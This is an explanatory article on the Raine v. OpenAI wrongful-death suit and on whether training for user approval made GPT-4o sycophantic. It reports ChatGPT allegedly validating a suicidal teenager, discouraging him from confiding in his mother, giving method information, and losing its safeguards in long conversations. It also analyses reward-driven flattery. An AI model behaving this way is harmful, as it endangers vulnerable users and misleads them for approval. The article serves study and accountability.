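# Raine v. OpenAI and the debate over chatbot sycophancy and safeguards in long conversations

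## The lawsuit and what it alleges

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. They are suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whose names they did not know when they filed. Edelson PC (2026), the parents' law firm, describes it as the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Another family had brought a similar case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, in October 2024.

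The suit drew attention to suspicions that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, encourage users to rely on them emotionally, and follow their safeguards less reliably as a conversation gets longer. No court has yet decided whether the parents' allegations are true. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and it is hard to determine what part a chatbot played in any one death. Anyone in the United States having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, and findahelpline.com lists services in other countries.

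### From homework to confidences

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), for which the parents' lawyers chose passages from Adam's chat logs. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War. In October he used it to study California's driving rules. He also asked it about universities and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024.

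Late that fall he began to write about himself. He described loneliness, boredom and anxiety, and said he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT replied that numbness can follow a loss and invited him to say more. The parents object that the early replies did not point him to a mental health professional. In December he wrote that when his anxiety got bad, he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT told him that he was not alone and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch." The parents argue that his message should have triggered every safety measure OpenAI had. A counselor might also begin by telling someone that such thoughts are common, so the reply is hard to judge without knowing what came next, which the complaint does not reproduce.

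The parents allege that ChatGPT began giving Adam information about suicide methods in January 2025. Some of these replies also referred him to a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. The complaint describes several suicide attempts in March and early April, which Adam reported to the chatbot. Some replies suggested medical attention, which the parents regard as far too weak a response. They say others steered him away from his family, including one that, after a difficult talk with his mother in late March, called it wise not to open up to her for now. By then he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

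Adam's parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. In them, Adam also said he had been suicidal since he was about 11, years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and points to that earlier history, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

### Sycophancy, emotional reliance and safeguards

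Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a user might insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot correctly answers that it is Canberra. When the user repeats the claim with some irritation, the chatbot apologizes and agrees that the capital is Sydney.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to harm a person's wellbeing or displace other people and activities. A man who used to phone his sister every evening might start telling a chatbot about his day instead, and after a month stop answering her calls. Heavy use alone would not qualify, since someone can spend hours a day with a chatbot on a programming project without either effect. OpenAI uses both terms, and said that GPT-5, a later model, had made progress on sycophancy and on avoiding emotional reliance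 (Fortune, 2025).

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful replies, including safety training, automatic filters and referrals to help. If someone sends a photo of wild mushrooms and asks whether they are safe to eat, a chatbot with a working safeguard declines to say yes and suggests asking a local expert. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its safeguards may not take effect in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

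A model such as GPT-4o first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but gives it no settled way of answering people. A later stage, called post-training, shapes how it answers. The developer has the model produce several replies to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences and gives each new reply a score, called the reward signal. Software then adjusts the chatbot in many small steps to make the kinds of reply that score well more likely. The ratings can come from paid reviewers, from another model that checks replies against written rules, or from users who press a thumbs-up button. If raters prefer flattering replies slightly more often than they should, this training can make the chatbot more flattering even if nobody instructs it to flatter people.

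The parents also make a stronger allegation, that OpenAI trained the model for engagement, meaning that it shaped the model, on purpose or in effect, so that people would use it more or return more often. Their evidence in the original complaint is mostly the pattern of the replies, which often ended with an offer to keep talking. That pattern fits their theory, but it also fits a model trained on the approval of raters who found such offers kind, and the logs alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous," though that admission was about the April 25 update, which OpenAI released two weeks after Adam died.

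### The legal claims

Most of the complaint's seven claims fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which a court can award compensation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) places the Raines among plaintiffs applying long-established tort doctrines to a new situation, harm allegedly caused by conversation with a language model.

The Raines bring strict product liability claims for both defective design and failure to warn, neither of which requires proof that anyone was careless. In California, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use or that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer can also be strictly liable for failing to warn of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about given the science of the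 time.

To prove negligence, the parents have to show that OpenAI owed its users reasonable care, that its conduct fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that harm resulted. Under both doctrines, they must also show that the defect or the carelessness was a substantial factor in Adam's death, but they don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the sole cause.

A wrongful death claim lets close relatives recover their own losses, such as companionship and financial support, when someone else's wrongful act or neglect caused a death. It sets no separate standard of fault, so here it depends on the strict liability and negligence claims. The survival action covers what Adam could have sued for had he lived. The remaining claim, fifth in the complaint, alleges that OpenAI violated California's law against unfair business practices by, among other things, practicing psychology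 without a license.

As for what was defective, the parents point to several features of GPT-4o:

- a memory function, switched on by default, that stored personal details and drew on them in later replies
- language that imitates human empathy, including first-person assurances of understanding
- sycophantic replies that validated whatever Adam expressed
- constant availability, together with replies that kept inviting another message
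- the absence of any mechanism that ended the conversations, alerted his parents or brought in a human

The parents also blame the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. They say it instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources, but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. They argue that OpenAI wrote these conflicting instructions in a hurry. Citing press reports, they allege that the company moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and cut months of planned safety testing to one week.

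The parents argue that a safer design was feasible: since ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a whole copyrighted book, OpenAI could have made it stop conversations about self-harm. In both refusals quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT declines a single request, and in one it then offers help with something else. This is decent evidence that OpenAI could train firm refusals, but weaker evidence that it already had a tool for ending a conversation, or that such a tool would recognize a crisis as readily as a request for a named book.

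The parents want money and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT, including age verification, parental controls, automatic termination of conversations about suicide methods, notice to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Clinicians and privacy advocates could reasonably disagree about some of these changes, partly because cutting off a person in distress has its own risks.

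OpenAI's main defense against strict liability is that the doctrine covers products and ChatGPT isn't one. Its court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service," according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have disagreed on similar questions. In the Character.AI case, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for claims aimed at specific design features. In 2023, a California court found Facebook closer to a service and dismissed a negligent design claim on that ground, which suggests that a win for OpenAI on this question could weaken some of the negligence claims too. The National Law Review also raises a difficulty for the plaintiffs that older product cases did not have. No engineer writes a language model's individual replies, so it may be hard to trace a harmful one to a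 design decision that OpenAI could have made differently.

### The counts from the chat logs

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and an OpenAI filter flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, figures that much of the coverage repeats. The filter put the probability of self-harm content above 50% for 181 of the flagged messages and above 90% for 23. The complaint alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

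These figures come from the parents' lawyers, who present them as an analysis of what OpenAI's own systems recorded but don't say who did the analysis or how the scores were obtained. The lawyers filed the complaint before OpenAI had to hand over any evidence, so the analysts probably worked from the family's copy of the chats. They could have run the messages through OpenAI's moderation filter, which the company offers to outside developers. That would show what the software flags, but what OpenAI's systems flagged at the time matters more for establishing what the company knew. Some of the coverage missed this difference. Fortune, for example, reported simply that OpenAI's systems had found the 377 messages.

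In their complaint, the parents emphasize that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did, 1,275 times to his 213. ChatGPT's total includes mentions in replies that urged him to call a suicide hotline as well as in harmful ones, and a reply that uses the word twice counts twice. Chatbot replies also tend to be longer than the messages they answer, which would raise the ratio whatever they contained. Storyboard18, drawing on the lawyers' analysis, reported 74 hotline referrals between December and April. Even if each used the word "suicide" three times, they would account for 222 of the 1,275 mentions, or about 17%, so referrals probably do not explain most of the total. The rest could still include expressions of concern and attempts to dissuade him, alongside the replies that the parents condemn.

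The 377 flags do not measure the quality of the replies, because elsewhere in the complaint the lawyers describe them as flags on Adam's own messages. They are evidence of his distress and of what a filter could detect. The filter was also erratic. It gave a self-harm score of zero to an image that the parents consider among the clearest warnings, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that OpenAI's software could reliably detect the danger. To learn how many replies were harmful, someone would have to read them in order and classify them, but as of late December 2025 the full conversations were not public.

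### Where the case stands in December 2026

The Raines have since amended their complaint (*Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*), and their suit is now one of a large group. In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven newer cases asked for coordination, a California procedure that puts related suits from different counties before one judge for their shared questions. Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the request on January 30, 2026, and granted it on February 3 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases," Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431.

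Early reports disagreed on its size. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while the signed order lists 12. The difference is probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. The petitioners had included it in an updated list, but Murphy left it out because he had no confirmation that they had given proper notice.

OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, but the order does not record their reasons. Coordination delayed their case, the oldest of the 12, because Murphy paused all of them until a coordination trial judge took over. In the meantime, Murphy allowed only talks about evidence requests already under way.

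The group has since grown. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization whose lawyers also appear on the original Raine complaint, announced three more suits in San Francisco. By December 1 Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report by the local news site The San Francisco Focal. The report is a weaker source than the court's own order. It calls the question of product or service central to the litigation and mentions no ruling on it. The court does not appear to have set a trial date for the Raines.

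## Three readings of the case

Adam's parents say that OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold people's attention and that their son died as a result. OpenAI says that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Several writers on AI blame poor training and testing instead, and doubt that anyone at the company meant to hook users. These views are more compatible than the court filings suggest. OpenAI could have trained the model badly even if that did not cause Adam's death. If it did contribute, the company still need not have wanted him to talk for longer.

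### Built to hold attention

In August 2025 the parents mostly blamed a rushed launch. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on October 22, alleges that OpenAI twice removed protections for suicidal users because refusals interfered with engagement. Jay Edelson, the parents' lead lawyer, called this an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement" in an interview with TIME (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*). The lawyers say the new allegations change their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

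The alleged history begins with guidelines from July 2022. When users asked for inappropriate content, including self-harm content, ChatGPT was supposed to give "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the first Model Spec. When users raised mental health, ChatGPT was now supposed to help them "feel heard and understood," encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources, but it "should not change or quit the conversation." In the revision of February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content, covered it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations," and kept the instruction not to quit the conversation.

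The lawyers connect the February revision to a later rise in both Adam's use of ChatGPT and the share of his chats that contained self-harm language. In their press summary, *News Alert* (2025), they say he had a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of which contained such language. They put the figures at 200 a day and 11% by March, and 300 a day and 17% by April.

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, has since made a similar argument about engagement. Its *Litigation Case Study* describes chatbots like ChatGPT as "optimized to harvest user intimacy" and treats the case as evidence of an industry-wide problem. The group is not neutral, since it advised the plaintiffs' lawyers on technical matters and helped publicize the suit. It has also blamed "engagement-maximizing design tactics" for the harms alleged in seven later suits.

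On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single argument than to eight independent ones. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns.

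The parents' history of the guidelines is weaker than it looks. In 2022 OpenAI defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Someone who confides that he feels suicidal isn't asking for such material, so the lawyers go beyond the text when they say that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. OpenAI also dates the change in tone much earlier. BMJ's *LLMs and mental health* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions and "shift into supportive, empathic language." If that is right, the supportive approach was more than a year old when GPT-4o came out.

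The lawyers also overstate the February revision. They write in *News Alert* that OpenAI "downgraded" its ban on encouraging self-harm, but OpenAI (2025) kept the ban in that version of the Model Spec: "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm." It made the ban a platform-level rule, which neither users nor outside developers can override, and gave the instruction about staying in the conversation a lower rank. In one of the Model Spec's examples, ChatGPT refuses a request for suicide methods. The lawyers acknowledge the ban in the amended complaint but call it ineffective.

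Edelson told Ostrovsky, "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems." The ranking of the rules weakens that argument about the rules as written, but it doesn't show how the trained model behaved. The dates raise a similar problem. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in May 2024, it intended the document as guidelines for researchers and the people who rate replies, and was still exploring whether models could learn from it directly. Publishing a revision on February 12 therefore did not necessarily change the model Adam was using on February 13.

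The rise from 1.6% to 17% is alarming but poor evidence of its cause. By the parents' own account, Adam made several suicide attempts in March and early April, and a worsening crisis would have increased both his use and the share of messages about self-harm regardless of what OpenAI changed. It is also unclear what the lawyers counted. At 300 chats a day, 17% is about 50 a day, or some 500 in the last ten days of Adam's life, which is more than the 377 messages the filter flagged over the whole period. Perhaps they searched for certain words instead of using the filter. They may also have treated a peak as typical, since elsewhere they give 300 as the number of messages he sent on a single day.

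The parents have a stronger case when they say that OpenAI chose to keep these conversations going. The Model Spec's examples of bad replies include one in which the assistant says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one, and gives a crisis line. Yet according to the amended complaint, a group of clinicians recommended a closely similar reply in a September 2025 open letter. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it was not human, that it could not provide the support needed, and that the user should contact a trusted person or 988. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team had told The New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off such conversations.

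So the choice was deliberate, but a company could make it for reasons other than engagement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *AI Craziness Notes* that ending the conversation is mainly a way for a company to avoid blame. He thinks most such chats begin with repeated advice to get help, and that some users turn to a chatbot after other people have ignored them or made them feel unsafe. Altman has denied the commercial motive, at least for a later model, writing in October 2025 that ChatGPT could act like a friend if the user wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing."

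That denial is not evidence, and OpenAI has been less forthcoming about the earlier decisions. Harrison Dupré asked the company why it had changed its guidance and whether it had consulted mental health experts. According to *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, it replied with condolences and a list of current safeguards.

### ChatGPT did not cause the death

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law, the company called the death "a tragedy" but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. Its lawyers point to Adam's earlier history of suicidal thoughts and say he looked for information about suicide from other sources. They also say that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times." That figure is consistent with the 74 hotline referrals in the family's lawyers' analysis, because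 it also includes suggestions to talk to someone he trusted.

According to Gizmodo, the company also argues that Adam broke its terms of use by using ChatGPT without the required parental permission, using it for a prohibited purpose, and getting around its safety measures. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a brief digest of the filing, also lists comparative fault and Section 230 as defenses. Comparative fault could reduce any damages in proportion to other people's share of the blame. Section 230 is a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, and it is far from obvious that it covers text that a company's own model generates.

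OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted "selective portions" of the chats that need more context. That is a fair complaint about any document written by one side's lawyers. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and said in December that the family wanted only some of them to remain sealed. The family's position makes it harder to suggest that they are hiding the context, though it doesn't prove that the context helps them.

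Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability. He pointed to harmful replies in the last days of Adam's life and said, "I don't think OpenAI can get away from that." The content of those replies matters more than their timing, since a product does not cause a death merely by being the last thing the person used.

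OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals could also help the parents. A referral is some evidence that the model had detected a danger, so a jury could reasonably ask why the conversations continued as they did. The terms of use seem too little protection for a product that, according to the Center for Humane Technology, had over 700 million weekly users in September 2025. It is easy to foresee that some teenagers will sign up without asking their parents, and that some people in crisis will talk to the chatbot about it.

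OpenAI has a better argument about the safety measures. AI policy writer Dean Ball noted in *For All Issues So Triable*, published in Hyperdimensional, that the parents' own complaint shows Adam telling ChatGPT his questions were for fiction. That makes some of the replies easier to explain, but it also raises the question of why such a simple story worked on a model with months of evidence about him.

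Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* makes a broader case for doubt that doesn't depend on OpenAI's account of the chats. Psychiatrists often fail to predict suicide even among their own patients, and one literature review found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. Techdirt argues that people who blame a chatbot claim to know why someone died when experts admit they don't. It accepts that a chatbot can make things worse for a person in crisis.

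This is a good reason for caution about any confident account. But much of the difficulty Techdirt describes comes from patients who hide their intentions, and Adam repeatedly told ChatGPT about his. Techdirt also applies a stricter test than the law does. It says there is no evidence that a person's hopelessness would have "evaporated" without the chatbot. The parents need to show only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death, so they could succeed even if Adam would have remained deeply unhappy without it.

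### Failures of training and testing

Mowshowitz, who also discusses GPT-4o's wider behavior, writes that "OpenAI should have to answer for what happened with Adam Raine," and that things can go very wrong in long conversations. He still expects that, across all conversations about suicide, chatbots do not make matters worse on balance, but he offers no data for this.

His comments about intention are about a different issue, the tendency of GPT-4o and other models to draw users into shared delusions. He sees "little to no intention behind this on any level." Borrowing a comparison from the researcher John Wentworth, he likens sycophantic models to subordinates who tell a boss what he wants to hear, because both adapt to immediate approval instead of the truth. Mowshowitz does not explicitly apply this explanation to Adam's conversations, though it would be natural to do so.

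He also summarizes work by Adele Lopez, who studied those delusions, not the Raine case. She found much less of the pattern before an update to GPT-4o on March 27, 2025, and thought a change to the model's memory on April 10 made the pattern worse. If she is right, the model's behavior was changing during Adam's last weeks for reasons with no obvious connection to the Model Spec.

Mowshowitz cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thinks of safety as something close to a single dial, so that work on one kind of risk need not come at the expense of another. Mowshowitz presents this as a remark about general priorities in AI safety, not about GPT-4o or the Raines.

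Ball, who discusses both the case and the model's sycophancy, is more critical of the safety field. He says researchers have better methods for measuring whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon than for judging how it should treat a troubled teenager. He also found no mention of sycophancy in the European Union's AI Act or in several prominent American bills, and he includes his own writing in the criticism. Mowshowitz, replying to a similar complaint from the writer Ben Recht, says many of the people warning about chatbots and delusions also worry about catastrophic risks. Ball and Mowshowitz could both be right, since a field can include people who give early warnings and still lack good tests.

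The parents' lawyers supply some of the best evidence for this reading. They infer from a later OpenAI report that the company tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on single prompts, even though people use ChatGPT for long conversations. Together with the shortened testing they allege, this looks like haste at least as much as a plan to create dependency.

The lawyers reject that interpretation. In the amended complaint, they call the weakening of safeguards over long conversations a real problem but "a distraction" from the decision to stop refusing. They add that ChatGPT often gave no warning, "not even in a first exchange." If the full logs confirm this, the length of the conversations cannot explain everything that went wrong.

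An innocent motive wouldn't clear OpenAI either. The strict liability claims don't depend on motive, and poor testing is a fairly ordinary basis for a negligence claim. Motive matters more to the allegation of intentional misconduct. According to Ostrovsky, the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them.

### Where the disagreements lie

The hardest dispute is over causation. California judges usually tell juries that conduct is not a substantial factor in causing harm if the same harm would have happened without it. The jury would therefore have to decide what would have happened to Adam if ChatGPT had answered differently, which nobody can observe.

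Read in order, the full logs could show what Adam Raine asked, what he already knew, how he responded to referrals, and whether he acted on a reply or had already decided. They could also show whether he drew back from his family before or after ChatGPT encouraged him to. But they record only what he chose to type. OpenAI appears to be looking for evidence about the rest of his life. It requested a full list of the people who attended his memorial, according to a Financial Times report that Ostrovsky cites.

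Psychiatrists could testify about his earlier risk and about how particular replies tend to affect someone in that condition. They would still be generalizing from other patients to him, and experts for the two sides will probably disagree. Computer scientists could test a proposed safeguard by giving the same version of GPT-4o similar conversations with and without it and comparing the replies. That could establish whether a safer design was feasible, but not whether it would have saved him.

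Internal documents are mostly evidence of what OpenAI knew and why it acted as it did. They might reveal whether anyone saw the warnings from Adam's account, what clinicians advised about ending conversations, and whether managers weighed user safety against usage figures. An email in which staff celebrated longer sessions would badly damage OpenAI's explanation of its motives, but it would not show that longer sessions caused Adam's death.

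The readings also differ on training. The parents say that OpenAI wanted more engagement, while Mowshowitz's explanation requires only a model that learns to please the people who rate it. The chat logs fit both explanations, so deciding between them requires evidence of how OpenAI trained the model and chose between versions. The disagreement about conversation length is easier to test. If safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, a model should handle the same message worse late in a long conversation than at the start of one. Adam's logs are not ideal for this comparison because his messages changed as the chats grew longer.

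A verdict would leave both technical questions open. OpenAI could win on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product, or because the jury was unsure about causation, without anyone deciding whether the model was sycophantic. The parents could win on failure to warn alone. Finding an AI company liable could encourage similar suits, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, but jurors in a civil case decide only what is more likely than not in the case before them. The two sides may also settle, as Techdirt says many companies do in cases involving suicide, in which case much of the evidence might never become public.

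## Whether training for approval made ChatGPT sycophantic

OpenAI has admitted that the April 25 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic and that training on users' ratings probably contributed. Adam Raine never used that version, which came out about two weeks after his death. But it is the best-documented case of ChatGPT becoming sycophantic, and it offers some evidence about the versions he did use.

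### The April 25 update

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). The model update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It did not explain what the primary signal measured or how much influence it lost. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

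Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

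The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post). OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and a vague feeling that something is off is hard to act on. But the warning may have been more specific. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report, citing three employees, that the team responsible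 for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. They also note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could probably have had one by 2025.

### How approval can outweigh quality

An invented example makes the mechanism easier to see. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest reply or an agreeable one. The honest reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while the agreeable reply scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are:

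- honest reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- agreeable reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The agreeable reply scores higher than the honest one when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.3, or when *w* is above about 0.43. With a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores 0.71 and the agreeable reply 0.62. With a weight of 0.5, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the agreeable reply 0.70.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how such a gap affects the trained model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. They assume that training favors high reward while keeping the model fairly close to its original behavior. A reply's new probability is then proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is how strongly training favors reward over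 staying close to the original behavior.

Suppose the model in the example originally gave the agreeable reply 20% of the time, and *β* is 40. Training with an approval weight of 0.3 cuts that share to less than 1%, while a weight of 0.5 raises it to about 65%, even though the change in weight alters each reply's score by less than 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of *e*^(*βr*) than correcting ones, where *r* is a reply's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. When training is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough. When it is strong, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones. Training has little to amplify if the model almost never agreed with the false belief beforehand. In their experiments, such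 gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup.

They define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, whereas the parents mostly object to replies that validated Adam's feelings and plans. The basic theorem covers any behavior that researchers can score, so it could also apply to excessive validation. Whether the theorem applies to GPT-4o depends on the rewards OpenAI used, which the company has not published.

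### The versions Adam used

In its May account, OpenAI said it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while." This helps the parents mainly as evidence of what the company knew, which matters for negligence and failure to warn. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time, Fortune reported. Neither fact establishes how sycophantic the earlier versions were, because a company can discuss a risk and write a rule against it without its product having a serious problem.

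OpenAI said the version it restored in the rollback had "more balanced responses." According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was a late-March update, known inside the company as GG, and it was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the reporters count GG among them. They say OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding.

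If GG was the default model from late March, Adam probably used it during the last two weeks of his life. But GG can't explain everything in the complaint, because his parents allege that ChatGPT began giving him harmful information in January.

User approval seems to have shaped GPT-4o well before April 2025. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on thumbs-up data earlier, but the company had been using another kind of feedback. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write that an internal shift toward user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The blogger ziyunli quotes further passages from the report, in which people involved in the training describe a method called "local user preference optimization." ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a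 day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

This makes it fairly likely that training for approval made the earlier versions somewhat sycophantic. It is much harder to say how much more sycophantic it made them, or which replies to Adam would have been different without it. OpenAI could investigate the size of the effect by giving the same prompts to each version of GPT-4o it released between September 2024 and April 2025, and to copies trained without user feedback.

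### Approval and engagement

Approval and engagement often rise together, although someone might give a thumbs-up to a recipe and not open ChatGPT again for a week, or return every night to a chatbot whose replies annoy him. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people talked to either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company could therefore train only for approval and still increase engagement.

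OpenAI also seems to have noticed the engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that users who got the April 25 update in A/B tests were more likely to come back daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In its account of the launch, OpenAI says it acted on "positive signals" from users and lists usage patterns among what its A/B tests track, but it doesn't mention return rates.

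If the employees are right, OpenAI chose between versions partly by how often people came back. That would in effect be training for engagement, even if no reward signal measured return visits.

Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), "Our goal isn't to hold your attention." It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful. These statements are consistent, since someone can make many short visits. But a return rate can't distinguish a person who finds ChatGPT useful from one who has come to rely on it emotionally.

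An internal OpenAI strategy paper for the first half of 2025 surfaced in the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, OpenAI listed "even interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors in the "broader game" and planned ways to boost daily usage. The Decoder elsewhere dates the paper to January 2025, while 9to5Mac dates it to late 2024.

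The paper is good evidence that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT every day, but much weaker evidence that it wanted them to confide in the chatbot instead of their families. The paper describes an assistant that answers questions, manages calendars, plans vacations and helps with code. The phrase about real people could also cover these tasks, since someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a travel agent has replaced an interaction with a person.

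Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states' argument about engagement closely resembles earlier claims against social media companies. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had less reason to prolong each visit, since it wrote in the strategy paper that it did not rely on ads. It still wanted enough usage to test new sources of revenue later in 2025.

The pressure to increase usage became more explicit after Adam's death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo, according to Schechner and colleagues. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that training on such signals had produced a "'wow' bump"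 in daily users. These reports don't prove what OpenAI intended in 2024, but they make it hard to believe that the company saw approval and engagement as unrelated.

### What sycophancy does to people

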